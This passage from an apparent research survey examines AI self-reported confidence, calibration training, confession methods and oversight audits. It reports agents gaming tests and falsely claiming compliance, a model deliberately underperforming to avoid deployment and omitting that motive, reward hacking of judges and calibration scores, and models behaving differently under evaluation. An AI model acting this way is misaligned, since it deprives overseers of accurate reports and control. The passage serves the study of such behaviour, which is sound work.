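That is a poor result for an easy task. The supervising agent could see each analysis's score, and within one data set, an analysis with a higher score necessarily has fewer others above it. The agent could therefore have ranked the analyses of each data set perfectly by giving lower estimates for higher scores, though differences between data sets would have reduced the overall correlation. Stability also doesn't guarantee accuracy, since analyses that share a mistake will agree with each other.

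### Why the studies disagree

Models were overconfident in all of these studies, but their AUROCs ranged from about 0.5 to 0.9. Chance may explain part of this spread. GPT-5.2-Codex had an AUROC of 0.58 after its coding tasks, and ChatGPT 5.6 had 0.71 on the conjectures. The difference is only about one standard error, because the ChatGPT figure is based on just nine successes.

The range of difficulty also matters, because pooling easy and hard tasks raises the AUROC. The household tasks ranged from a single gesture to a sequence of goals, while the coding tasks all came from one benchmark of substantial repairs. Hathidara (2026) measured the effect in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, on household tasks described in text. Before calibration training, the AUROC over the first three steps was 0.69. It was 0.83 when Hathidara compared average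 confidence between tasks, but only 0.61 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. The 0.61 figure comes from 20 tasks and has a 95% interval from 0.52 to 0.70.

That is close to the value implied by GLM-5.2's choices among repeated attempts. It is also the fairest comparison with navigation, because FRE would score 0.5 among registrations with the same setup. The agents seem to score a little higher than that, though far below their pooled figures.

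In studies that collect confidence at every step, late steps come disproportionately from failures because failed attempts tend to run longer. In Hathidara's study, a score that simply declined with each step ranked the full set of steps better than the model's confidence did. The same effect may inflate other figures from the middle of tasks.

Estimates at the end are better than estimates midway in some studies but not in others. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long tasks had an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of those attempts went on to succeed. At the end, their average confidence was 65%, and they were much better at detecting failure. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut found that several leading models became more overconfident as they worked, and that newer and larger models were generally no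 better at ranking, except within the Claude family. This makes it less likely that the household study got better results than the coding study just because its models were newer, although Barkan and colleagues didn't test the models from either study.

More of the difference probably comes from what the assessor could check. In *Last Step Matters*, the agents reported their confidence alongside their own actions, after seeing the results of earlier ones. The household agents could look at the room, and GLM-5.2 could read error messages and test output. Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers could read a patch but not run it, and they did little better than chance.

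Permission to run code isn't enough, however. The agents in *FeatureArc* wrote their own tests and edited their programs until the tests passed, and a pass raised the chance of real success by only five percentage points. A direct experiment would give reviewers the same patches under three conditions: reading only, running the coding agent's tests, and running tests that someone else wrote and the coding agent never saw.

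## Methods for making self-reports better calibrated

Suppose it rains in a town on 30% of days, and a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain every day. The ECE is 0, the Brier score is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$ and the AUROC is 0.5. The forecast is right on average but doesn't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Engineers' estimates of a navigation system's average target error have the same limitation.

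A second forecaster looks at the sky and predicts a 50% chance of rain on half the days and 10% on the other half, and it rains at those rates. The ECE is still 0, but the Brier score falls to 0.17 and the AUROC rises to 0.74. A forecaster who always says 80% could switch to 30% by counting past rainy days, but matching the second forecaster takes information about each day.

A model's self-reports can need a correction to their level of confidence or more information about the case. Many methods that lower expected calibration error (ECE) correct only the level. For example, the bug-finding prompt mostly lowered all of GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates together.

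### Recalibration on graded answers

The cheapest method leaves the model alone and corrects its number afterward. Someone grades a few hundred answers, compares the results with the stated confidence $c$, and fits a formula that turns $c$ into a corrected value $\hat c$. Two common formulas work with the log-odds, $\operatorname{logit}(c)=\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, and use $\sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$ to turn the result back into a probability:

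$$\text{temperature scaling: }\ \hat c=\sigma\!\left(\frac{\operatorname{logit}(c)}{T}\right)\qquad\qquad \text{Platt scaling: }\ \hat c=\sigma\bigl(a\operatorname{logit}(c)+b\bigr)$$

A temperature $T$ of 2 turns a confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) into 0.75 (odds of 3 to 1). Raising the temperature further never lowers 0.9 below 0.5. Platt scaling can also shift the log-odds, because it multiplies them by $a$ and then adds $b$. With $a=1$ and $b=-2.2$, it turns 0.9 into 0.5.

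*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) fitted both formulas to eleven small models, using 200 graded questions from each of two benchmarks. On school science questions, Gemma3-1B was right 25.5% of the time, with an average confidence of about 94%. Temperature scaling cut its ECE from 0.687 to 0.262, close to the lower limit of 0.245, which is the gap between 50% and the model's accuracy. Platt scaling cut it to 0.030. Neither method changed the AUROC, which was 0.516.

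The AUROC had to stay the same because it depends only on which answer in each pair has the higher confidence. If a correction $g$ is strictly increasing, then $g(c_1)>g(c_2)$ exactly when $c_1>c_2$, so the correction preserves every ordering and every tie. Temperature scaling is always strictly increasing, and Platt scaling is whenever $a$ is positive. These methods therefore correct the overall level of confidence but can't add information about the individual case. After Platt scaling, Shen could find a confidence threshold that kept the error rate below 20%, with 95% confidence, for only three of the 22 combinations of model and benchmark.

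The overall level of confidence also has to be corrected again when the cases change. The best temperature for Qwen2.5-7B was 0.97 on the science questions and 8.94 on questions about common misconceptions. With these temperatures, a stated confidence of 0.9 becomes 0.91 on the first benchmark and 0.56 on the second.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) tested how well calibration transfers between domains, using thirteen models that graded other models' answers in eight domains, including math, code and summaries. Platt scaling fitted in one domain did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling fitted on just 16 graded answers from the new domain did harm in 9%. Each test set had only 24 questions, so results for individual transfers are noisy, but the comparison suggests that a few labels from the new domain are more useful than a larger number from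 elsewhere.

Ungraded answers from the new domain can't replace those labels. Suppose the questions and confidence scores look identical in two new domains, but answers with a confidence of 0.8 are right 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any method that uses only the questions and scores must make the same correction in both, so it will be off by at least 25 percentage points in one of them. Afrin and Shihab proved a general version of this result. A method without labels has to assume something about how the scores relate to correctness.

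### Calibration from agreement between two samples

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, assume that answers a model tends to repeat are more likely to be right. Sampling many answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so they sample only two per question and record whether the two answers agree. One record is nearly useless on its own, but averaging over many questions with similar confidence scores gives the rate of agreement at that score. They then use isotonic regression to fit a non-decreasing step function from score to agreement rate. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to generate only one answer per question.

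They tested the method on nine models and five sets of math and general questions. One version corrects the model's token probabilities. The other first trains a small classifier to predict agreement from the model's activations, which could add information about the case.

| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
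| Classifier trained on agreement (five samples per question) | 0.084 | 0.708 |
| Same procedure trained on graded answers | 0.051 | 0.732 |
| Agreement among 100 samples, measured on each question | 0.090 | 0.836 |

The first version corrects only the level of confidence. The slight drop in AUROC is possible because a step function can map different scores to the same value, which creates ties. The classifier corrects both the level and the ranking. Without using graded answers, it achieves about two thirds of the ranking improvement they provide, but it still performs much worse than sampling the same question 100 times.

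When Zollo and colleagues fitted the correction for token probabilities on one set of math problems and used it on another, the corrected probabilities had an ECE of 0.140, compared with 0.101 without correction. The classifier, trained with two samples per question, had an ECE of 0.095. Both versions helped when the shift was between languages or between sets of general questions.

Neither version can detect a mistake that the model repeats every time, and training on agreement even teaches the classifier to trust such answers.

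### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

Developers can also train the model itself to state better probabilities, provided the reward doesn't favor exaggeration. Let $p$ be the chance that an answer is right, given everything the model can detect about it, and let $q$ be the confidence it states. The outcome $y$ is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected Brier penalty is

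$$E\left[(q-y)^2\right]=p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, so the expected penalty is smallest when $q=p$. A score with this property is called a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking scores lack it. If the penalty were the plain distance $|q-y|$, its expected value would be $p+q(1-2p)$. The forecaster in the rainy town would then do best by saying 0% every day.

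The last term also creates an incentive to find more information, since it averages 0.21 for the forecaster who ignores the sky and 0.17 for the one who looks. A Brier reward can therefore lead to both repairs if the model has any information that distinguishes its good answers from its bad ones.

Used alone, however, the reward has a loophole. A model could write nonsense, state a confidence of 0% and pay no penalty. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) closes it by adding a point for a correct answer, in a method called RLCR:

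$$R=y-(q-y)^2,\qquad E[R]=p^2-(q-p)^2$$

When the model states its true probability $p$ of being correct, its expected reward is $p^2$, which increases with $p$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating the true probability that it is correct.

This wouldn't work with every proper scoring rule. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the logarithmic score, whose penalty has no upper limit, would still reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose. If an answer has a 50% chance of being right and the model honestly reports 50% confidence, a point for correctness plus the logarithmic score has an expected value of $0.5-\ln 2=-0.19$. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns 0, which is higher. With the Brier score, the honest attempt earns 0.25 on average.

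### Reinforcement learning with calibration rewards

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to each question, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. If the score counts only correct answers, the model's stated confidence doesn't affect it. In *CALIBER*, a 7-billion-parameter model's AUROC fell from 0.64 to 0.50 after 500 steps of such training.

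*CALIBER* trains a model to state its confidence once before reasoning and again after answering. The first confidence is trained to match the fraction of several attempts at the question that succeed, and the second to match whether the particular answer is correct. Each confidence receives a Brier-type reward, and a correct answer earns a separate point. The labels came from 30,000 math problems with numerical answers that a program can check.

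The table compares the models' post-answer confidence before and after calibration training. Only the first row uses the same kind of problem as the training. GPQA has hard multiple-choice science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA have short factual ones.

| Test set | ECE, 7B model | AUROC, 7B model | ECE, 30B model | AUROC, 30B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math problems | 0.21 to 0.03 | 0.64 to 0.81 | 0.14 to 0.02 | 0.61 to 0.80 |
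| GPQA | 0.42 to 0.09 | 0.58, unchanged | 0.25 to 0.03 | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28 to 0.08 | 0.76 to 0.81 | 0.30 to 0.11 | 0.60 to 0.86 |
| SimpleQA | 0.72 to 0.30 | 0.59 to 0.67 | 0.89 to 0.40 | 0.58 to 0.67 |

On math, the training fixed both flaws. The researchers chose the best checkpoint using the same math problems they report results on, which makes the results in that row look somewhat better than they should, but they made no further choices for the other three rows.

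The improved ranking carried over in most cases, which is impressive for training that used only math, but the improvement in the overall level of confidence carried over less reliably. On SimpleQA, where the larger model got 5% of the answers right, its confidence was still off by an average of 40 points. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with the 0.05 it would have received by always stating 5% confidence. On GPQA, the smaller model's Brier score of 0.246 was slightly worse than the 0.236 it would have received by always stating its accuracy.

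Most of the improvement on math comes from the Brier reward rather than from asking twice. RLCR, which asks only once, gave the larger model an ECE of 0.029 and an AUROC of 0.81. Asking twice helped more under distribution shift, with an ECE of 0.025 on GPQA compared with 0.130 for RLCR. The smaller model also used information from its own work to update its confidence, which on the unfamiliar test sets rose by an average of 5 points between the two reports when the answer was right and fell by 3.6 points when it was wrong.

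Another method in the comparison asks for confidence only before the reasoning. With the larger model, its ECE on math was an excellent 0.023, but its AUROC of 0.508 and Brier score of 0.143 were almost exactly what a forecaster would get by always giving the same probability.

#### Confidence that sticks to a few values

Reinforcement learning can reward only the confidence scores a model actually writes, and most models write high ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to math problems from three models and found that fewer than 5% had a stated confidence below 0.5, and that wrong answers had the same few high values as right ones.

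Training does little to change this. If the model states the value $c_i$ with probability $\pi_i$, and $\eta_i$ is the internal score that determines how likely it is to do so, the push that training gives to that score is

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i}=\pi_i\,(u_i-J)$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating $c_i$ and $J$ is the average reward over all the values. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model says 0.9 in 999 responses out of 1,000 and 0.3 in the other. The push toward 0.3 is then about 250 times weaker than if the model said each value half the time.

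When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, ECE fell but AUROC didn't rise over the training run they tracked. The model mostly shifted its confidence ratings among a few values it used often. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of math problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Still, in their final comparison on eight math benchmarks, RLCR had an average AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.72 for the original model.

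Their remedy is a round of supervised training before the reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question 50 times, and each attempt gets a confidence target halfway between the question's success rate and its own result. If 40% of the attempts succeed, the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2, so the targets still average 0.4. The model then trains on an equal number of examples for each target, so it learns to use the whole scale.

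| Training | Math: ECE | Math: AUROC | Other subjects: ECE | Other subjects: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Supervised round only | 0.14 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.61 |
| RLCR only | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Both | 0.09 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.71 |

Outside math, the supervised round alone improved the level but made the ranking worse. It improved both when combined with reinforcement learning, and the same was true for four other reinforcement learning methods. The average error on unfamiliar subjects was still large, at 18 points.

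Two other groups found the same clustering. In *CALIBER*, the confidence before reasoning collapsed to a handful of values unless the researchers trained it by itself first. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that right and wrong answers received the same few confidence values even after calibration training. Its method, CREDO, does not sample the confidence as text, so training can use the calibration error to adjust the model directly.

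### Training models to report errors and rule-breaking

An agent's report can also leave out something the agent did, such as rewriting a test to make it pass. Correcting the agent's stated confidence doesn't help here, because the user needs to know what the agent did in that particular case.

Without special training, models differ greatly in how much they admit. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), when agents had broken a rule, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported compliance in 12 of 20 final reports, and Qwen 3.8 27B did so in none of 10. In *Criminal Career Patterns in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers 44 model versions, agents worked on tasks whose instructions conflicted with a faulty test. Agents mentioned the conflict in about 83% of reports when they hadn't cheated and 51% when they had.

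#### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write a "confession" after its answer. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate model scores the confession only for honesty. That score does not affect the reward for the answer, so a model that cheated can earn a reward for admitting it without losing the reward it got by cheating.

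The method needs no labels showing whether the model broke a rule. It relies on a true admission being easier to support with evidence than a false denial. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a programming task on which an honest solution has a 10% chance of passing and a trick has a 50% chance, so the trick earns more reward on average. But a model that used the trick can point to it in the confession, and if the judge accepts that evidence more than half the time, admitting the trick earns more reward on average than a denial that works half the time.

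In one test, OpenAI trained a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model learned to fool the judge by labeling its sentences with false word counts. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate during training and eventually reported nearly every failure.

The trained model also did well on tests that differed from its training tasks and that OpenAI had designed to provoke misbehavior. On average, the probability that it broke an instruction and didn't confess was 4.4%. OpenAI defines this as a share of all responses, so the share of violations that go unreported is higher. For example, if the model broke instructions in 20% of its responses, it would fail to confess 22% of the violations.

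It is less clear how much of this comes from the training. Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had behaved well, the untrained version was already mostly accurate. When it had misbehaved, the untrained version often said it was unsure whether it had failed an objective, while the trained version was more likely to say that it had. This change is useful, but it could reflect more thorough checking as well as greater honesty. A test of honesty would need a model that lies in its confessions before the training.

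Almost all the missed violations came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. Confessions therefore work best on deliberate shortcuts and worst on errors that affect both the answer and the model's review of it. They can also omit motives. In a test where scoring above 50% would have kept the model from being deployed, some confessions disclosed wrong answers but not that the model had given them deliberately to stay under the limit. Barak and colleagues add that a model might honestly answer the questions we ask but leave out problems we didn't know to ask about.

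Training the same network to answer and to confess could also change its answers. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting the honest reporting in a small add-on that is switched off while the main model works.

#### Whether honesty training carries over

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on only 770 short examples. In each one, the model answered a school-level question rightly or wrongly and then said truthfully whether the answer was right. They then gave the model a hidden goal in a long task, such as sharing a user's location, and told it to keep the goal secret. When asked directly, the original model always denied having such a goal. The trained model almost always admitted it, and falsely admitted one at most 1% of the time. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden goals detected with the share of admissions that were true,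 rose from 0 to 0.98.

The training didn't reduce how often the model completed its hidden goal. The hidden goal was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose text it could read. The test measures willingness to report and provides little evidence about mistakes the model hasn't noticed.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, tried a wider range of lies. They trained Gemma 3 models on thousands of labeled examples to answer "Did you lie?" The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lies used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking the models without this training. The labels were also a problem, since about a quarter changed when another model reviewed them with full information.

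In one kind of test, the model learned from examples in the prompt that a star marked the right answer. The researchers then put the star on a wrong option. The model often chose it and gave a plausible explanation based on the question, without mentioning the star. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that the process that writes the explanation may have no access to the real cause of the choice. If so, labeling the explanation a lie can't teach the model to recognize it as one. They didn't test this inside the network, but it is consistent with their prompting results, in which models detected lies better when asked about an assistant in a transcript than when asked about themselves.

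## Using self-reports in oversight

The overseer of an AI system can accept, check or refuse an output. In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 results, 700 are right. The model states a confidence of at least 0.9 for 80% of the right results and 60% of the wrong ones, and the overseer accepts every result at or above that level.

| | Right | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted (0.9 or more) | 560 | 180 | 24% |
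| Held back (below 0.9) | 140 | 120 | 46% |
| Whole batch | 700 | 300 | 30% |

An overseer who took the reports at face value would expect at most 74 errors among the 740 accepted results, but there are 180. The threshold lowers the error rate a little, from 30% in the whole batch to 24% among the accepted results. The model would have to give high confidence to only 21% of its wrong results, instead of 60%, to bring that rate down to the 10% implied by its reports.

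A stricter threshold isn't necessarily safer. If half of the 560 correct results and two thirds of the 180 wrong ones have confidence of at least 0.99, raising the threshold to 0.99 brings the error rate back up to 30%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) makes the general point that the risk among accepted items need not fall as the threshold rises.

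### Which results are worth checking

The same paper gives a rule for when a check pays for itself. Let $q$ be the probability that a result is right, $L$ the loss from an error, $c$ the cost of a check, and $r$ the probability that the result is still wrong after the check. Accepting the result costs $(1-q)L$ on average and checking it costs $c+rL$, so checking is cheaper when

$$q<1-r-\frac{c}{L}$$

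In the example, $q$ is 0.76 for the accepted results and 0.54 for the rest. Suppose 5% of results are still wrong after a check. If an error is less than 2.4 times as bad as having to do a check, the overseer should check nothing. If it is more than 5.2 times as bad, the overseer should check everything. The model's confidence affects the best decision only when the ratio is between those two values.

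Believing the reports leads to a different policy, because with $q=0.9$ for the accepted results, checking them wouldn't seem worthwhile until an error cost 20 times as much as a check. If an error costs ten times as much, this policy accepts all 740 results, which costs the equivalent of 1,800 checks, while checking them would cost 1,110.

Refusing makes sense when a right answer is worth less than the effort of finding it. If a check only sorts right results from wrong ones, checking the 260 results below the threshold yields 140 usable ones, which is almost two checks per usable result.

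The kind of answer an agent gives can be a better guide to whether it is right than its stated confidence. *READY or Not* (2026) tested agents whose verdict on a case was yes, no or one of two kinds of "indeterminate." They were right 86% of the time when they answered yes and 34% when they called the case medically ambiguous, but their average confidence fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. Within each kind of verdict, confidence still helped a little in telling right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.61 to 0.67). An overseer could check every "medically ambiguous" verdict, and check the others only when confidence falls below a threshold.

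### Auditing the accepted results

In practice the overseer doesn't know which results are wrong, and has to check a random sample to find out. A sample of 200 accepted results would contain about 49 errors, which gives an error rate of

$$0.245\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.245\times0.755}{200}}=0.245\pm0.060$$

An audit of this size therefore measures the error rate to within about 6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That rules out the 10% implied by the reports, but it doesn't show that the threshold helps, because 30% is just inside the interval. To show that it does, the overseer also needs to check some results below the threshold. In a sample of 100 of these, about 46 would be wrong, give or take 10, which is clearly worse than the accepted results.

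If an audit makes 300 checks and finds no errors, the overseer can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 1%. At an error rate of $p$, the chance of 300 clean checks in a row is $(1-p)^{300}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take 3,000 clean checks. These bounds assume that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only 80% of them, 300 clean checks show only that the rate is below about 1.25%.

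The audit sample has to resemble the cases that matter. Suppose the model moves to harder work and gets only 30% of its results right, but still reports high confidence in 80% of the right results and 60% of the wrong ones. Then 64% of the accepted results are wrong, while the estimate from the old audit is still 24%. Rare cases cause a similar problem. If 5% of the accepted results concern drug doses, a random sample of 200 will include about ten of them. Finding no errors in those ten is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, so the overseer should draw a separate, larger sample of doses.

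Rejected outputs need an audit too. In a hypothetical example in *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026), three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers, and human experts accept 120 of those. These totals are consistent with the AI reviewers having found all of the good papers or only 13% of them. But the reviewers' choices overlap little, which suggests they missed some. If they tend to favor the same papers, an audit of 192 of the 800 papers they didn't nominate should find at least 36 more good ones.

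### Low confidence and high confidence

Low confidence can justify a check, but high confidence alone is not enough reason to skip one. In the example, the odds that a result is right are 7 to 3 before anyone looks at the confidence. Low confidence halves those odds, while high confidence raises them by only a third. An unnecessary check also wastes some time, whereas a missing one can let an error through. Surgeons can similarly treat a very large fiducial registration error as a warning, but a small one does not justify cutting closer.

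In the coding study by Kaddour and colleagues, 62% of the estimates for failed attempts were at least 0.7, while only 11% of the estimates for successful attempts were below 0.3. Waiving checks for estimates of 0.7 or higher would therefore have let most of the failures through.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated reviews of American food-assistance payments in which an AI system flags likely errors for staff. The AI cannot detect some types of error, however well it detects others. When it caught 60% of the detectable errors, 17 jurisdictions reached their target by reviewing only flagged cases, and 25 reached it by combining this with ordinary review. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and were not observed in real offices.

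The rule about low confidence fails when a model's low confidence doesn't predict errors, as with the coding agents whose confidence fell equally for good and bad work. Checking their least confident results would find no more errors than checking a random sample, which would also measure the error rate. Overseers should therefore compare error rates above and below the threshold before they use low confidence to choose what reviewers check.

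Another result from Kaddour and colleagues counts against the rule. They took either the lower or the higher of each model's two estimates, one made before the work and one after. The lower estimate was better calibrated, but the higher one had a better AUROC for GPT (0.68 against 0.57) and Claude (0.65 against 0.54), with little difference for Gemini. A doubt that appeared in only one of the two estimates was apparently a poor sign of failure. The study had too few successes to settle the question.

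Even informative doubts can overwhelm reviewers. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a report that Stripe's coding agents produce more than 1,300 sets of changes a week for people to review, and notes that this number doesn't measure how carefully anyone reads them. If low confidence sends reviewers more work than they can handle, the overseer has to rank the doubtful results by how much harm an error would do or reduce the amount of work sent for review.

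Once an audit supports a tool's stated confidence, reviewers can skip some checks when that confidence is high. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much of an AI tool's output a regulated firm would have to review. The firm would have to review everything if the tool stated no confidence, but only 49% if the tool had to cite its sources and state its confidence. With that reduced review, the remaining errors stayed within the firm's tolerance in 17 of 20 configurations. Reviewing everything would have doubled the work in those 17, but a firm could not know in advance whether its configuration was one of the other three.

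### When confidence becomes a target

A confidence threshold loses its value if the agent can keep trying to pass it. Suppose the agent in the example states its confidence in each result three times and submits the highest number. If the three numbers vary independently, 99% of the right results and 94% of the wrong ones now pass. The error rate among accepted results rises from 24% to 29%, almost the same as the rate with no threshold. Rerunning a model until it sounds sure has the same effect. Similarly, when a surgeon drops the worst-fitting marker, the displayed fit improves but the alignment gets worse on average.

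Training can apply the same pressure. If a model earns a reward whenever a reviewer accepts its work, and reviewers accept confident work more often, the model will learn to state high confidence. Some rewards for calibration, such as the logarithmic score, can also reward a model for answering wrongly on purpose, which Tan, Lin and Motani (2026) call "confidence reward hacking" in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*. They found that this can happen selectively on practical data sets, and that rewards designed to rule it out were resistant to it. They also found that the choice of reward can push a model toward overconfidence or underconfidence.

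Developers can also overfit by selection. If they compare twenty versions of a model on the same 200 questions and release the one with the lowest calibration error, part of its lead will be luck. To avoid this, they need a sample that nobody uses to train the model, choose a version or set the threshold, like a landmark that a surgeon leaves out of the fit. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the same problem with alignment benchmarks, where it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the tests.

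### Assessors that share the model's errors

An overseer might ask a second AI system to review the 740 accepted results. Suppose it approves 90% of the 560 right ones and 60% of the 180 wrong ones. That leaves 504 right and 108 wrong, and the error rate falls from 24% to 18%. But a reviewer built on the same model may share the misunderstandings behind the errors and approve all 180 wrong results. The error rate then rises to 26%, because the review has removed only right results.

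Ahuja's results support the same conclusion. Adding a step in which the tool verified its own work cut the share that people had to review from 49% to 44%, but the remaining errors exceeded the tolerance. The tool also took 2.3 times as long as in its plain configuration.

Agreement among several AI reviewers has the same limitation. In the example from *Multi-Agent Screening*, unless the reviewers make their errors independently, their nominations alone cannot rule out that every nominated paper is good or that none are.

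Some checks on an agent's answers don't require a second opinion or an answer key. In their study of how stable an agent's conclusions are, Rewolinski and colleagues also compared its answers on the original data with its answers on shuffled data. An agent that answers yes about equally often in both conditions isn't basing its answer on the data. For five of the 11 data sets, the agent consistently answered yes, and its answers were clearly different from those on shuffled data. The other six failed at least one of these checks, although the agent answered yes in at least one run for every data set. Most of these classifications settled within five runs, but the closest cases needed many more.

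#### A model with a reason to misreport

Besides making the honest mistakes discussed so far, a model may have a reason to misreport. For instance, training may have rewarded it for getting work past reviewers, or a frank report might lead someone to stop it from pursuing a goal. Its reports could then be accurate on ordinary work and false only where a false report would benefit the model, so good average calibration would offer little protection.

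A random audit isn't much better if such cases are rare. If one accepted result in 1,000 is a deliberate misreport, an audit of 300 has only a 26% chance of including one, and the checker still has to recognize it. Overseers therefore need to examine the most consequential actions individually, whatever the model reports about them.

Models may also behave differently when they recognize a test. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites the company's earlier work with OpenAI, which found that models' awareness of evaluation and oversight affects their behavior. That work also found that models can increasingly favor a grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. An overseer can reduce this problem by auditing a sample of real work chosen after the model submits it, so nothing marks the audited cases in advance.

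Low confidence is easier to believe from such a model, since admitting a fault usually works against its interests. But a model could also report false doubts to hide an ability or waste reviewers' time. Kaddour and colleagues point to research on protocols that are meant to work even if the monitored model tries to subvert them. In some, a weaker but trusted model audits the stronger one.

### What users and evaluation reports need

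A user who sees "95% confident" can't tell how often results with that rating have been right. A more useful display would add the record, such as "We checked 200 results with this level of confidence, and 49 were wrong." Researchers haven't yet shown that such a figure improves decisions, and the game with the simulated tumor was too small to settle the question.

The case for making checking easy is stronger. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes research on people who accept incorrect AI outputs, which found that participants engaged more when checking took less effort or when the consequences of an error were more obvious. A display could therefore link each claim to its source, name the tests that ran and who wrote them, and list any files the agent didn't open. The same work describes a website where every agent output arrives as a list of changes in a fixed format and the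 agent cannot publish a page itself, a restriction that works even when the agent's confidence is wrong.

A developer's evaluation report should give readers enough information to redo the calculations in this section. Assuming the tasks in the first batch are similarly difficult, the main entries for the example might look like this.

| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Accepted at a confidence of 0.9 or more | 740 of 1,000 |
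| Errors in a random audit of accepted results | 49 of 200 (95% interval 19% to 31%) |
| Errors in a random audit of the other results | 46 of 100 (37% to 56%) |
| AUROC within tasks of similar difficulty, using the threshold alone | 0.60 |
| Errors in accepted results on harder, unfamiliar work | 127 of 200 (57% to 70%) |

A pooled AUROC could hide the weak ranking in the fourth row, and a report without the last row would omit the result that matters most to someone with a new kind of task. Readers can use the audit sizes to judge how reliable each figure is, provided the report also gives the number of different tasks, since ten attempts at one task provide much less evidence than one attempt at each of ten tasks.

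Developers should state how they score refusals. In their multiple-choice benchmark, ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored a refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence, because leaving refusals out would favor models that refuse the hardest questions. They also reported average confidence minus accuracy with its sign, which shows whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, unlike expected calibration error. Developers should also report whether confidence was part of the training reward, since a good score means less if the model trained on similar questions.

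Even the basic figures would be an improvement on the model releases that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed.

### Outside assessors

A developer that grades its own model chooses the tasks, the threshold and the results to publish. In the fall of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside assessors work inside their companies.

On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a six-member team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic wants evaluators to have expertise in how evaluations can go wrong and to hold no equity in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the team's conclusions, but it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access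 to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The earlier terms were weaker. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, although it made no redactions.

Redaction soon became the main difficulty. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. When a UK parliamentary committee asked about the redactions, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland declined, in a letter of December 4, to provide the missing information because it could speed up other developers, but accepted that this "makes it hard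 for others to verify METR's work" (White, 2026). Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's, which is an improvement, but they still can't check the evidence themselves.

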